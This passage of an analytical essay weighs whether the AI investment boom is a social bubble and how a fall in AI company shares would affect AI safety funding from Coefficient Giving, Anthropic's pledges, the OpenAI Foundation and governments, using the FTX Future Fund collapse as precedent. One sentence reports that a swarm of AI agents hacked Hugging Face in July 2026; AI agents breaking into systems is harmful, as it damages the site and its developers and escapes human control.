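| 19 November, close | just over $97 | +17% |
| 24 November, lowest | $75.61 | −9% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| 3 December, close | about $121 | +46% |

Nvidia's share price rose by about 60 percent in nine days. Sober estimates of its future earnings are unlikely to have risen nearly as much. The shares had jumped 31 percent on 23 November, when Jensen Huang returned as chief executive, according to 凤凰网's *美股收盘* (2026), a Chinese market report. Huang may be very valuable to Nvidia, but a move that large suggests that investors had been very unsure what the company was worth.

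Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while three brokers stayed positive. Both reactions could reflect either a financial bubble or ordinary disagreement about an unusual company. Wang and Chen cite research by Greenwood and colleagues, who found that a crash was more likely after an industry's shares had risen sharply, especially if prices were volatile and companies were selling new shares. Average returns, however, were not necessarily low. By that standard, AI shares are risky but not necessarily overpriced.

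### Rivals, friends and customers

In late 2025, Goldman Sachs set up a team to finance AI infrastructure, days after its chief executive, David Solomon, warned about the market. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, takes this as a sign of how strong the fear of missing out had become. Setting up the team may have been a sound business decision, because Goldman could earn fees from lending that it considered risky for others, but it still helped to keep the boom going.

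Schmidt's defence of the boom is better evidence of people taking their cue from one another. When asked whether AI companies might overinvest, he told Thornhill that the investors must expect enormous returns or they wouldn't take the risk, and added, "These people are not stupid." He treats other people's spending as proof that it makes sense. If enough investors reason this way, they could all assume that someone else has worked out the likely returns when nobody has.

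Start-ups are the clearest cases. In July 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had released a product. According to an investor quoted by Storm, Murati described an AI company with the best people but said "we can't answer any questions". Investors had little to go on except the founders' reputation and one another's interest.

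Nvidia and its competitor AMD were among the investors, and AI companies spend much of their money on chips. Economists call a deal circular when a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Suppose chipmakers put half of every dollar they receive back into AI companies, which spend it all on more chips. One dollar from an outside customer then leads to chip orders of:

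**1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = $2**

This is the same sum as in Sornette's word-of-mouth model, with money in place of persuasion. Losing a dollar of outside demand likewise removes two dollars of orders. Circular deals can make sense for both sides, for example when a supplier knows more about a young company than a bank does. But they make sales a poor guide to how much outsiders want the product. Wang and Chen suggest mapping these links across the industry to see how much demand depends on continued funding.

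The four largest spenders may be driven by competition rather than encouragement. Wang and Chen point out that a cloud company that stops investing could lose its customers to a rival. Each company may then be right to spend heavily, even if all of them would earn more if they all spent less. In the companies' accounts, this kind of arms race can look exactly like a social bubble.

Reluctant rivals in an arms race might welcome a way out, but enthusiasts in a social bubble wouldn't. The September calls for slower AI development from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI therefore fit an arms race better than shared enthusiasm. However, a call for everyone to slow down requires very little of the people making it, and two months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Semafor that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

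### Borrowing and fear

The boom was at first funded mostly with money that profitable companies already had, but borrowing is growing. Landoni and Wang cite a *Financial Times* estimate that companies issued about $466 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, by October, compared with $101 billion in 2025. Borrowing is riskier than investing profits because a company must repay the loan even if the data centre earns nothing. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of its offering for ordinary investors. The rise in debt and the shares set aside for ordinary investors both suggest that people have become more willing to take risks.

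Many investors are nevertheless frightened. In November 2025, more than half of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey thought AI shares were already in a bubble. A few weeks earlier, Meta's shares had fallen 11 percent after it reported record revenue but said it would spend more on AI. In 2026, demand rose for insurance against companies failing to repay their debts. On the day of Anthropic's record listing, the main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows because of worries about AI.

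News of OpenAI's flat revenue sent tech stocks down again on 4 December. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, dropped to its lowest price in more than three years. Nvidia lost 7.8 percent, though it also had other problems, including a late financial report and a Senate hearing about the suspected diversion of its chips. Adam Sarhan, who runs a financial website, said it was "not the first time" the market had doubted the boom, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026).

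Investors pushed Anthropic to a record one day and Oracle to a three-year low the next, so they still seem to be worrying about risk and choosing between companies. The growth in borrowing is the stronger sign of a bubble, because a lender can gain only the interest but may lose the whole loan.

### Results that have already arrived

People who expected AI to improve quickly have been right. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. It has doubled about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

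Costs have fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about thirteenfold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

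This weakens the argument by Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, that the boom must fail. Storm gave four reasons in December 2025: AI revenue won't cover the cost of the data centres, companies will have to borrow on a huge scale, suppliers can't build fast enough, and larger models have stopped getting much better. The fourth reason was wrong. Storm also treated coding as a job for specialised tools that would pay off without huge data centres, but METR's results come largely from software tasks, which general-purpose models now do.

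Storm was right about borrowing, which has more than quadrupled. The shortage of electricity, equipment and workers is also real, but Landoni and Wang think it could protect investors by limiting how much overcapacity the industry can build. Storm was much too certain about revenue, though, in claiming that there is "no world" in which the spending pays off. At BCG's ratio, it would pay off if sales doubled twice more, provided that later spending didn't raise the required sales too far.

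Progress in the models also does not guarantee early profits. Wang and Chen cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which businesses used AI widely but struggled to turn trials into company-wide gains. They suggest that firms first have to reorganise their work, train people and improve their data, much as factories had to reorganise before they benefited from electricity. Investors who expect quick profits because the models have improved quickly may be confusing the speed of technical progress with the speed at which businesses can profit from it.

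### How AI could succeed and investors still lose

Customers may keep most of the benefit. If the price of a given ability falls thirteenfold in a year and customers use five times as much of it, the sellers' revenue from it drops by about 62 percent. Sellers therefore have to keep offering abilities that nobody else can match. Schmidt said a company with superintelligence would be worth "a very, very large number". That assumes rivals don't reach the same point soon afterwards and push the price down.

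The price of the shares matters as well. On 3 December, before the close, Anthropic was worth $1.57 trillion, about 48 times its annual revenue at the rate of early 2026. Suppose its revenue grows fivefold over the next five years, to $162 billion, and it keeps a quarter of that as profit. If investors then pay 20 times its profits, the company will be worth:

**0.25 × $162 billion × 20 = $810 billion**

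Anthropic would have become one of the most successful companies in history, but its shareholders would have lost almost half their money. For them to earn 10 percent a year, revenue would have to grow almost sixteenfold. That could happen, since revenue in early 2026 was running at about seven times the 2025 rate, but the share price already reflects much of that growth.

Share prices can rise and fall in a pattern that looks like a bubble without investors having made a mistake. Wang and Chen describe a model by the economists Pástor and Veronesi in which investors are learning how productive a new technology is. At first, the technology's failure would hurt only a few companies, so investors can reduce their risk by owning other shares too. If the technology spreads through the whole economy, owning other shares no longer protects them. They then want a higher return for holding the shares,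 and the price may fall even though the technology works.

### What Sornette and Hobart expect

Sornette has no doubt that AI is a social bubble. In an interview for Peter Hinssen's *Dragon Kings, AI and the Opportunity Hidden Inside Uncertainty*, conducted before Anthropic's listing, he puts it in the same class as Britain's railway boom and the internet boom. He would bet any amount of money that a serious crash is coming soon, but declines to give a date. He expects people to take one or two decades after the crash to turn the leftover infrastructure and knowledge into lasting growth.

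However, he now uses the term differently. In the interview, a social bubble is one attached to genuine technological progress, whereas a purely financial bubble, such as the one in American housing before 2008, leaves nothing useful behind. AI clearly counts as a social bubble in this sense because the technology is real, but that isn't evidence that people have committed too much to it. His forecast of a crash is also weaker than those his group recorded in 2009, because the earlier forecasts had dates and could turn out wrong.

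The analogy with the internet boom has limits too. According to Sornette, people needed at most 5 percent of the optical fibre companies had laid, but unused fibre can still be useful ten years later. Many AI chips don't stay useful that long, although the buildings, power connections and research may last much longer than the chips.

Hobart and Huber think people are too cautious about AI. They would probably call the AI boom an inflection bubble, the kind they value, and wouldn't mean "bubble" as a criticism.

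The evidence suggests that parts of the boom are a social bubble. Investors in start-ups without products are clearly relying on one another, and some lenders to speculative data centres probably are too. The four largest companies look more like rivals in an arms race, with real sales, growing debts and some private doubts. An arms race can last longer than shared enthusiasm because nobody wants to be the first to stop. It also leaves less money for work that doesn't help a company keep up.

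### What would show that it isn't a bubble

The best evidence on whether the AI boom is a social bubble would be the forecasts that directors saw when they approved the spending. If those forecasts showed a profit on cautious assumptions, and the directors would have approved about as much without the excitement around them, the boom isn't a social bubble. Neither a crash nor large profits would settle the question, because sensible bets can fail and reckless ones can succeed.

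Outsiders will rarely see such papers, but they can look for other signs over the next few years:

- By the end of 2029, when most chips bought in 2026 will be out of date for advanced work, customers who receive no money from AI suppliers are paying at least $261 billion a year for what the 2026 spending built.
- A company with disappointing returns cuts its own spending while its rivals increase theirs.
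- Lenders charge much more for speculative data centres than for ones with reliable customers, and turn some of them down.
- Investors accept a year or two of missed targets because they had never counted on quick profits.

A spending cut by one company would be especially informative, because it would show that company following its own calculations while others kept spending. If the four largest companies all cut their budgets within a few months, with no change in customer demand, the case for a social bubble would be much stronger.

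### Alarm among safety supporters

The same tests give a different result for people who support AI safety. They certainly influence one another, which is partly why Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic in September and the later statement against the company spread so quickly. But people give up very little by reading a post or signing a statement. Gisler and Sornette look for people who give up money, time or safer careers, and far fewer have done that.

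Coxon did make a sacrifice by leaving the company two months before the largest stock market listing on record. Coxon left out of alarm about AI that improves itself, and *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes "growing alarm" across the industry. In the same month, Dario Amodei publicly called for slower development, even though his company stood to gain from speed. Neither was promoting a wonderful new research programme, as von Braun had promoted the Moon landing.

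Alarm can spread and go too far, just as enthusiasm can, but alarmed donors and enthusiasts would react differently to the same news. If someone proved that advanced AI was harmless, an alarmed donor would be relieved and stop giving, while an enthusiast for the mathematics of neural networks might carry on. If the Alignment Research Center's theory failed, the enthusiast might lose interest, but the alarmed donor would look for another method.

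Many people feel both hope and worry about AI. Amodei, for example, is hopeful that slow work will produce an "MRI for AI", but he also warns that AI is moving too fast.

Safety supporters don't seem to have overspent. Shulman and Thornley estimate that governments spend far too little, and even someone who rejects their probabilities would struggle to call $20 million in federal grants a mania. Researchers who do slow work don't promise quick results either. The Alignment Research Center is still working on tiny networks and isn't encouraging anyone to expect a solution next year. Some supporters are now more willing to take risks with their careers and donations, but mostly because they fear something else more.

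On this evidence, support for AI safety is not yet a social bubble, and alarm drives most of its growth. Alarm helps slow research by bringing in people who would never have cared about a mathematical theory, but it also makes them impatient. A donor convinced by Coxon's post that self-improving AI is close will probably fund a campaign to stop it, or tests that work on next year's models, before funding ten researchers for ten years. If the campaign slows AI down, the researchers may gain more from the extra time than they would have from the donation.

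## Where AI safety money comes from

Employing ten researchers for ten years at $300,000 each per year would cost $30 million. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they misbehave. The field of AI safety can therefore already afford a slow project of this size. If AI shares fell, the amount of funding left would depend on who the donors are and what they own.

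### Coefficient Giving

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed more than $1 billion in 2025. Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Semafor.

Those totals cover every cause that Coefficient supports, including global health and farm animal welfare. Half of the 2026 total is for charities that GiveWell recommends, which mostly fight disease and poverty. Coefficient's technical AI safety team made a little over $140 million in grants in 2025, up from $40 million in 2024. These figures exclude grants for AI policy.

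Coefficient is still the field's dominant funder. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in early 2025 that Moskovitz and Tuna provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Many groups got about 80 percent of their budgets from them.

The couple's fortune began with Facebook shares, which are now much like AI shares because Facebook's parent company, Meta, is one of the biggest spenders on AI. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

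Coefficient's growth will probably make it more dependent on AI companies. In an account for Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna writes that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", at which they would eventually use up their fortune. Other donors gave more than $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, and Anthropic's newly rich staff are the obvious source of the next increase. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had basically no idea how much these donors would give.

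The Redwood grant has already had one practical result. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI later asked Redwood and one other group to analyse the breach. Berger says such expertise would not exist without philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations. That conclusion is premature for Redwood, because Coefficient made the grant a year before Anthropic's listing and probably paid for it mainly with Facebook money, but it may well be true of the next grant that size.

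### Other private donors

Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He has described his policy, roughly, as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. This deliberate spillover gives him more to donate when AI companies do well, which is also when the danger is probably growing fastest, but recipients could lose funding in a crash.

Cryptocurrency has also paid for a lot of AI safety work. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created Ethereum, gave $665 million in cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb endowed the Navigation Fund, which increased its grants from $4 million in its first year to more than $60 million by 2025, though not all of this is for AI. These fortunes don't depend on AI profits, but they can vanish for other reasons. When the cryptocurrency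 exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its grantees lost funding.

Older foundations, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, have the least direct connection to AI companies, but their endowments are still exposed to a fall in technology shares. If the eight technology companies that make up nearly 40 percent of America's main share index lost half their value, a fund that held the index would lose about a fifth of its value, even if every other share held steady.

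### Anthropic's founders and staff

Pledges by Anthropic's seven founders are the largest potential source of money for AI safety, and the least certain. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, and each has pledged to give 80 percent of their stake to philanthropic causes. Anthropic describes the pledges in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have no legal duty to give anything and have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

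They also can't sell most of their shares yet. The restrictions last up to a year after the listing, though they may lift on some shares after about six months.

Founders sometimes keep shares so they don't lose control of their company. Anthropic has largely removed that obstacle. A founder who keeps at least 2 percent of the shares they held at the listing still helps decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). They could give away the other 98 percent without losing any say.

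Anthropic has also put 846.8 million of its own shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The table shows how the value of both commitments changes with the share price. The last row is hypothetical.

| Share price | Founders' pledge | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|
| About $59 (last private funding round) | $79 billion | $50 billion |
| $83 (offer price, 18 November) | $112 billion | $70 billion |
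| About $121 (3 December) | $164 billion | $102 billion |
| $16.60 (80 percent below the offer price) | $22 billion | $14 billion |

The pledge doubled in value in less than six weeks without the founders promising one more share.

The fund could grow faster than the share price. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to it for every 50 percent rise in value, measured from a baseline that Canelakes reports as the offer price. The first increase would come at $124.50, only about 3 percent above the price on 3 December. At $124.50, a fund that held 7 percent of the company would be worth roughly $148 billion, more than twice its value at the listing, while the share price would have risen by half.

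About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a separate matching scheme. For each share pledged to charity, Anthropic adds three if the employee is long-serving and one if they are newer. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring another $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, points out that the company books this as a non-cash expense and that its shareholders bear the cost. Investors who know nothing about AI safety therefore help pay for whatever these employees choose to support.

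Anthropic expects all these arrangements to dedicate roughly 20 percent of its shares to the public good, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). Little of this money is available now. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and may then put the shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no yearly minimum for grants.

Money pledged to "the public good" may go to causes other than AI safety. Amodei presented the founders' pledge in January as a response to the concentration of wealth, and the Public Benefit Fund may give money directly to particular groups of people. Anthropic has already committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places people in nonprofits, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which lobbies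 for AI safeguards, but none of these four sums is a grant for safety research.

### The OpenAI Foundation

Of all the sources of AI safety money, the OpenAI Foundation depends most heavily on a single company. It is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and it owns about 26 percent of the company. That stake was worth around $220 billion earlier in 2026, when OpenAI was valued at about $850 billion.

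In October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to two areas, health and "AI resilience". The second covers ways for society to withstand the harm AI may do, which is broader than research on making AI systems themselves safe. Berger told Semafor that AI resilience overlaps with work Coefficient has funded. But the foundation hired one of his colleagues, Jacob Trefethen, to lead its work on using AI to prevent and treat disease, and medical research could easily use most of the $25 billion.

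If OpenAI's value fell by 80 percent from $850 billion, the foundation's stake would be worth about $44 billion. The foundation could still pay the full $25 billion, but doing so would take more than half of that stake.

### Company teams and governments

AI companies fund safety research by paying salaries and providing computing power, and they rarely sell shares for that purpose. Some rely on investors much more than others. Google can pay its researchers out of advertising profits, but OpenAI runs at a loss, so investors in effect pay for part of its safety team.

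A company's public promise to a safety team is also a poor guide to what the team receives. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It broke up the team ten months later, and people familiar with the work told reporters that the team had never received the promised share.

Government money is the least sensitive to share prices because it doesn't come from selling stock in AI companies such as Anthropic. The British government started what is now the AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year. Much of that pays for testing new models, which is quick work, but the institute also funds outside research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside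 £59 million for Safeguarded AI, the programme on mathematical guarantees, which is much slower work than testing.

Governments have other weaknesses as funders. Berger says the American and British institutes have struggled to keep staff, which he sees as a reason for philanthropists to build up the expertise first. A crash could also hurt public research by causing a recession, which would reduce tax revenue and give ministers more urgent things to pay for.

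### Why the totals disagree

Political opponents of AI safety have published their own funding totals. Fortune (2025) reports that Nirit Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Weiss-Blatt's map covers hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, as well as people who study the risk. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used it to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

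In a more recent count, the Bull Moose Project, an American political group, claims that a network around Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, calls the *New York Post*'s account of this report deceptive. There is good reason to be suspicious of the numbers. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in total, much of it for causes such as malaria prevention. The $37.8 billion equals the value of the Anthropic founders' pledge at the company's February valuation, and the founders haven't said how much of it will go to AI safety. The report counts a little over $611 million in gifts to candidates, political groups and safety organisations, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

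The large numbers in this debate mix different things, so adding them up would be meaningless:

| Source | Figure | What it covers | Link to the value of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $140 million in 2025 | Grants for technical AI safety | Moderate, probably rising |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the offer price | Revocable pledges to any cause | Almost complete |
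| Anthropic's staff, with matching | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Pledged shares for any cause | Almost complete |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | A commitment to health and AI resilience | Almost complete |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | Testing and research | Indirect |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | One research programme | Indirect |

Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient, estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that grantmakers direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety and will soon direct more than $1 billion.

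That is still tiny beside spending on AI as a whole. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet expect to spend about $732.5 billion on capital investments in 2026, and could match the $1 billion by diverting 0.14 percent of that spending. In 2025 they invested roughly $2,900 for every dollar that Coefficient's technical safety team gave away.

### Forty billion dollars a year

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spent 10 percent of that a year, they would spend $37 billion, which Berger rounded to "$40-ish billion" in the Semafor interview. That amount would equal the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations.

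Berger was talking about American giving to all causes. Americans gave a record $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so the new money would add about 6 percent. Many causes will compete for it. Dwarkesh Patel offered to match $250,000 of donations for farm animals, and donors claimed the whole amount in less than two days. Patel then helped organise dinners about factory farming for staff at AI companies. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings influence many tech donors, told the Associated Press that the new money was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty.

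The donors may also spend much more slowly than Ransohoff assumed. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that, like earlier rich people, they will give closer to the minimum than the maximum. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, and giving at that rate would halve the projection to $18.5 billion.

The share that goes to AI safety matters even more, and Berger's projection doesn't include one. If donors spend 10 percent of their assets a year and direct 10 percent of that to safety, the field gets $3.7 billion a year. If they spend 5 percent and direct 2 percent of that to safety, it gets $370 million, which might not be more than it gets now.

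### If AI companies lost 80 percent of their value

In October 2026 Austin Chen, a co-founder of the funding platform Manifund, wrote a list of questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy and collected comments from about five people. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Chen first asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years.

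One person, who is generally optimistic about these companies, thought the chance of an 80 percent fall was "not that low" and would have guessed higher than the 10 percent estimate from Anthropic's model Claude. Another proposed leaving the forecast to AI systems, arguing that they now forecast better than people. These are quick guesses, but a fall that large wouldn't require anything very strange. From the offer price, it would leave Anthropic worth about $300 billion, not far below the $380 billion at which investors valued it in February.

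Chen also asked how exposed safety funding is, and suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of money in AI, as well as the companies' staff and the OpenAI Foundation. Suppose that 70 percent of a $1 billion yearly budget comes from AI holdings. If these fall by 80 percent and donors keep giving the same fraction of their wealth, the budget becomes:

**$1 billion × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = $440 million**

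The 70 percent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If 30 percent of the money came from AI holdings, $760 million would be left, compared with $280 million if 90 percent did. Donors whose money comes from outside AI might also give less. If their giving fell by a fifth in the original example, the total would drop to $380 million.

Donors could protect the budget by giving a larger share of what they still had, but that would be very hard. Someone who normally gives 10 percent of their fortune each year would have to give 50 percent after the crash to donate the same amount.

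One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be "worth much less in that world". The reasoning seems to be that slower AI development would leave less danger to prevent. This is plausible for tests of next year's models, but slower development also gives long research projects a better chance of finishing in time, so each dollar spent on them could be worth more after a crash than before it.

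The effect on safety research also depends on whether AI companies lose revenue or only market value. Chen's question covers both, but share prices can collapse while sales and models keep improving, as would happen if investors had paid too much. The danger from AI would then continue on roughly the same schedule, with less than half of the safety budget. That is the worst combination for the field, and Chen's commenters don't distinguish it from a general slowdown in AI.

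Still, the sums that Anthropic's founders, staff and fund have promised are so large that a crash wouldn't necessarily shrink the safety budget below today's level. They are worth about $250 billion at the offer price. An 80 percent fall would leave $50 billion, and if the owners spent a tenth of that each year, a fifth of it on safety, the field would receive $1 billion a year from this source alone. But the founders can revoke their pledges, and people who have just lost 80 percent of their wealth may want to keep the rest.

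### How much reaches slow research?

None of these totals separates slow safety research from quicker work. The best clue to the split is the terms of individual grants, which mostly favour short projects.

Coefficient Giving's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research warned that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. According to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, Coefficient would pay for computing, research projects "typically lasting 6-24 months", new academics setting up their laboratories, and new or existing organisations. The last two can support long-term work, since a laboratory or nonprofit may outlast the grant that started it. But a group that relied on two-year project grants would need five in a row to last ten years. If each of the four renewals had an 80 percent chance of success, the group would have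 only a 41 percent chance of receiving all five grants.

Company grants can be smaller and narrower. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for adapting AI models. Some suggested topics are fundamental, such as why training a model on a narrow task sometimes makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. But credits don't pay salaries or help mathematicians who work with pen and paper.

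Safety research inside AI companies is under stronger pressure to help current products, because safeguards for next month's model have a deadline and a customer, unlike theoretical work. Companies can still fund slow research, as Anthropic does with interpretability, at least when their products also benefit.

The shortage of people to choose projects is another obstacle. Hazell counts 30 to 60 people worldwide who seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If they directed $1 billion a year, each would have to place $17 million to $33 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could therefore take years to reach anyone.

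Busy grantmakers may prefer established groups with results to show, which puts theorists at a disadvantage. But a grantmaker who funds ten researchers for ten years has to evaluate them only once, rather than five times with two-year grants. If evaluators are scarcer than money, longer grants could save them a lot of time, provided they accept that bad grants will also last longer.

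## What happens to slow research when enthusiasm fades

A ten-year research project can end in its third year because its donor has lost the money or because people have stopped believing in the research. Another donor who still thinks the work is worthwhile can replace the lost money. Lost credibility is worse because it drives away other donors too.

### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety has already suddenly lost one of its largest donors. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Its causes included AI safety and preventing catastrophic pandemics, and it especially wanted to support projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

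By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. About $20 million of this was for AI, compared with $30 million for biological risks and recovery from catastrophes, and $34 million for the effective altruism movement. McAleese estimates in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* that the fund gave AI safety projects $32 million between February and August. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023, so the new fund was on course to become the field's largest donor. Some of its money went to slow work, including $1.5 million for Lionel Levine's research on alignment theory at Cornell University.

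The FTX Future Fund had committed over $210 million across all causes by 1 September 2022, according to an article on the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher (*The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million*, 2022). A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the fund's awards at $150 million to $200 million. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, a day after the fund's staff resigned. The staff wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour "many committed grants" (Fortune, 2022), and many grantees never received what the fund had promised them.

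Even groups that had already received their money could not count on keeping it. FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations, and they recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. Stanford University agreed to return all its FTX gifts, which were largely for pandemic research. The gifts were made between November 2021 and May 2022, before FTX collapsed, and totaled about $5.5 million according to a lawsuit reported by Fortune (2023). Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, repaid what it had received from FTX in 2022. Its American branch paid $22.5 million and its British branch about $4.2 million, according to a forum post by habryka. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money.

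The repayments resulted from fraud, for which a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried. An ordinary fall in AI shares wouldn't let anyone reclaim a grant a charity has already received, but it would threaten money that donors have promised and not yet paid, which includes nearly all of the Anthropic founders' pledges.

### Who suffered and who filled the gap

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received $1.25 million from FTX and later decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. *Funding from FTX* (2022) calls this a "particularly straightforward decision", because ARC had not spent most of the money and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. By 2024, ARC had returned the grant, minus legal and administrative costs.

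Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an online forum for alignment researchers, was in a much worse position. It had already spent almost all of its roughly $4 million from FTX. It had run out of money by early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. The Alignment Research Center did work that was slower and harder to judge, but the center had cash in the bank and more than one donor.

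Open Philanthropy, the obvious funder to turn to, invited the fund's grantees to apply for help in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, but warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them. It planned to judge them by its usual standard, with some allowance for the value of stability. It also gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, not counting its support for organisations.

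But Open Philanthropy, which had stepped in to help, was also losing money. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, in large part because Meta's share price fell. In November, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI safety and its other long-term causes, and its staff ranked past grants to decide which ones they would still make.

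Two months later, Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, described the result in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023). He estimated that about 55 percent of the money granted over the previous 18 months would have met the new standard. Borderline projects could still get money, but staff would hesitate to make very long commitments to them, in case the standard rose again. That is a serious problem for slow research, because a theory that has not yet produced results may well look borderline.

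Open Philanthropy's total giving still rose, from about $400 million in 2021 to more than $650 million in 2022, and Berger expected it to pass $700 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy could afford the increase because it had been spending slowly. Karnofsky calculated that spending on the long-term causes could roughly double before it reached a rate that would use up the available capital within about 20 years. Moskovitz and Tuna have less room to raise their giving again, since they are now approaching their spend-down rate. They were also lucky that Meta's shares nearly tripled in 2023.

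Other donors helped too. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away mostly Jaan Tallinn's money, expected to increase its grants from about $18 million in 2022 to between $30 million and $42 million in 2023. Several new grantmakers also appeared, but with much smaller budgets. Two of them could fund relatively few of the roughly 1,100 applications they received in total.

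Small grants were harder to protect. The Long-Term Future Fund, which often supports individual researchers, expected a shortfall of $450,000 a month. By mid-September 2023 it had raised about $1.1 million, and matching money from Open Philanthropy brought the total to $3.3 million. Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, thought this largely solved the problem for about six months. It is hard for a fund to promise a researcher five years of support when it raises enough for only six months at a time.

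Skoglund and Jona estimate that the collapse cost long-term causes several hundred million dollars a year, compared with what people had expected. The Future Fund had never paid out money at that rate, so much of the lost money had existed only in people's plans. Losing it can still harm a charity that has hired staff or signed a lease because it expected the money. The same could happen to a charity that expands now because it expects donations from Anthropic's staff in 2027.

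### A fixed share of the genome budget

The Human Genome Project gave one kind of slow research a much steadier income. Answering a reporter's question at a press conference, James Watson promised that part of the budget would go to studying the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. The programme began in 1990, "almost as an afterthought", a later director recalled in an article by the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2014). It reportedly received 3 percent of the budget at first. In 1993 Congress required the institute to set aside at least 5 percent.

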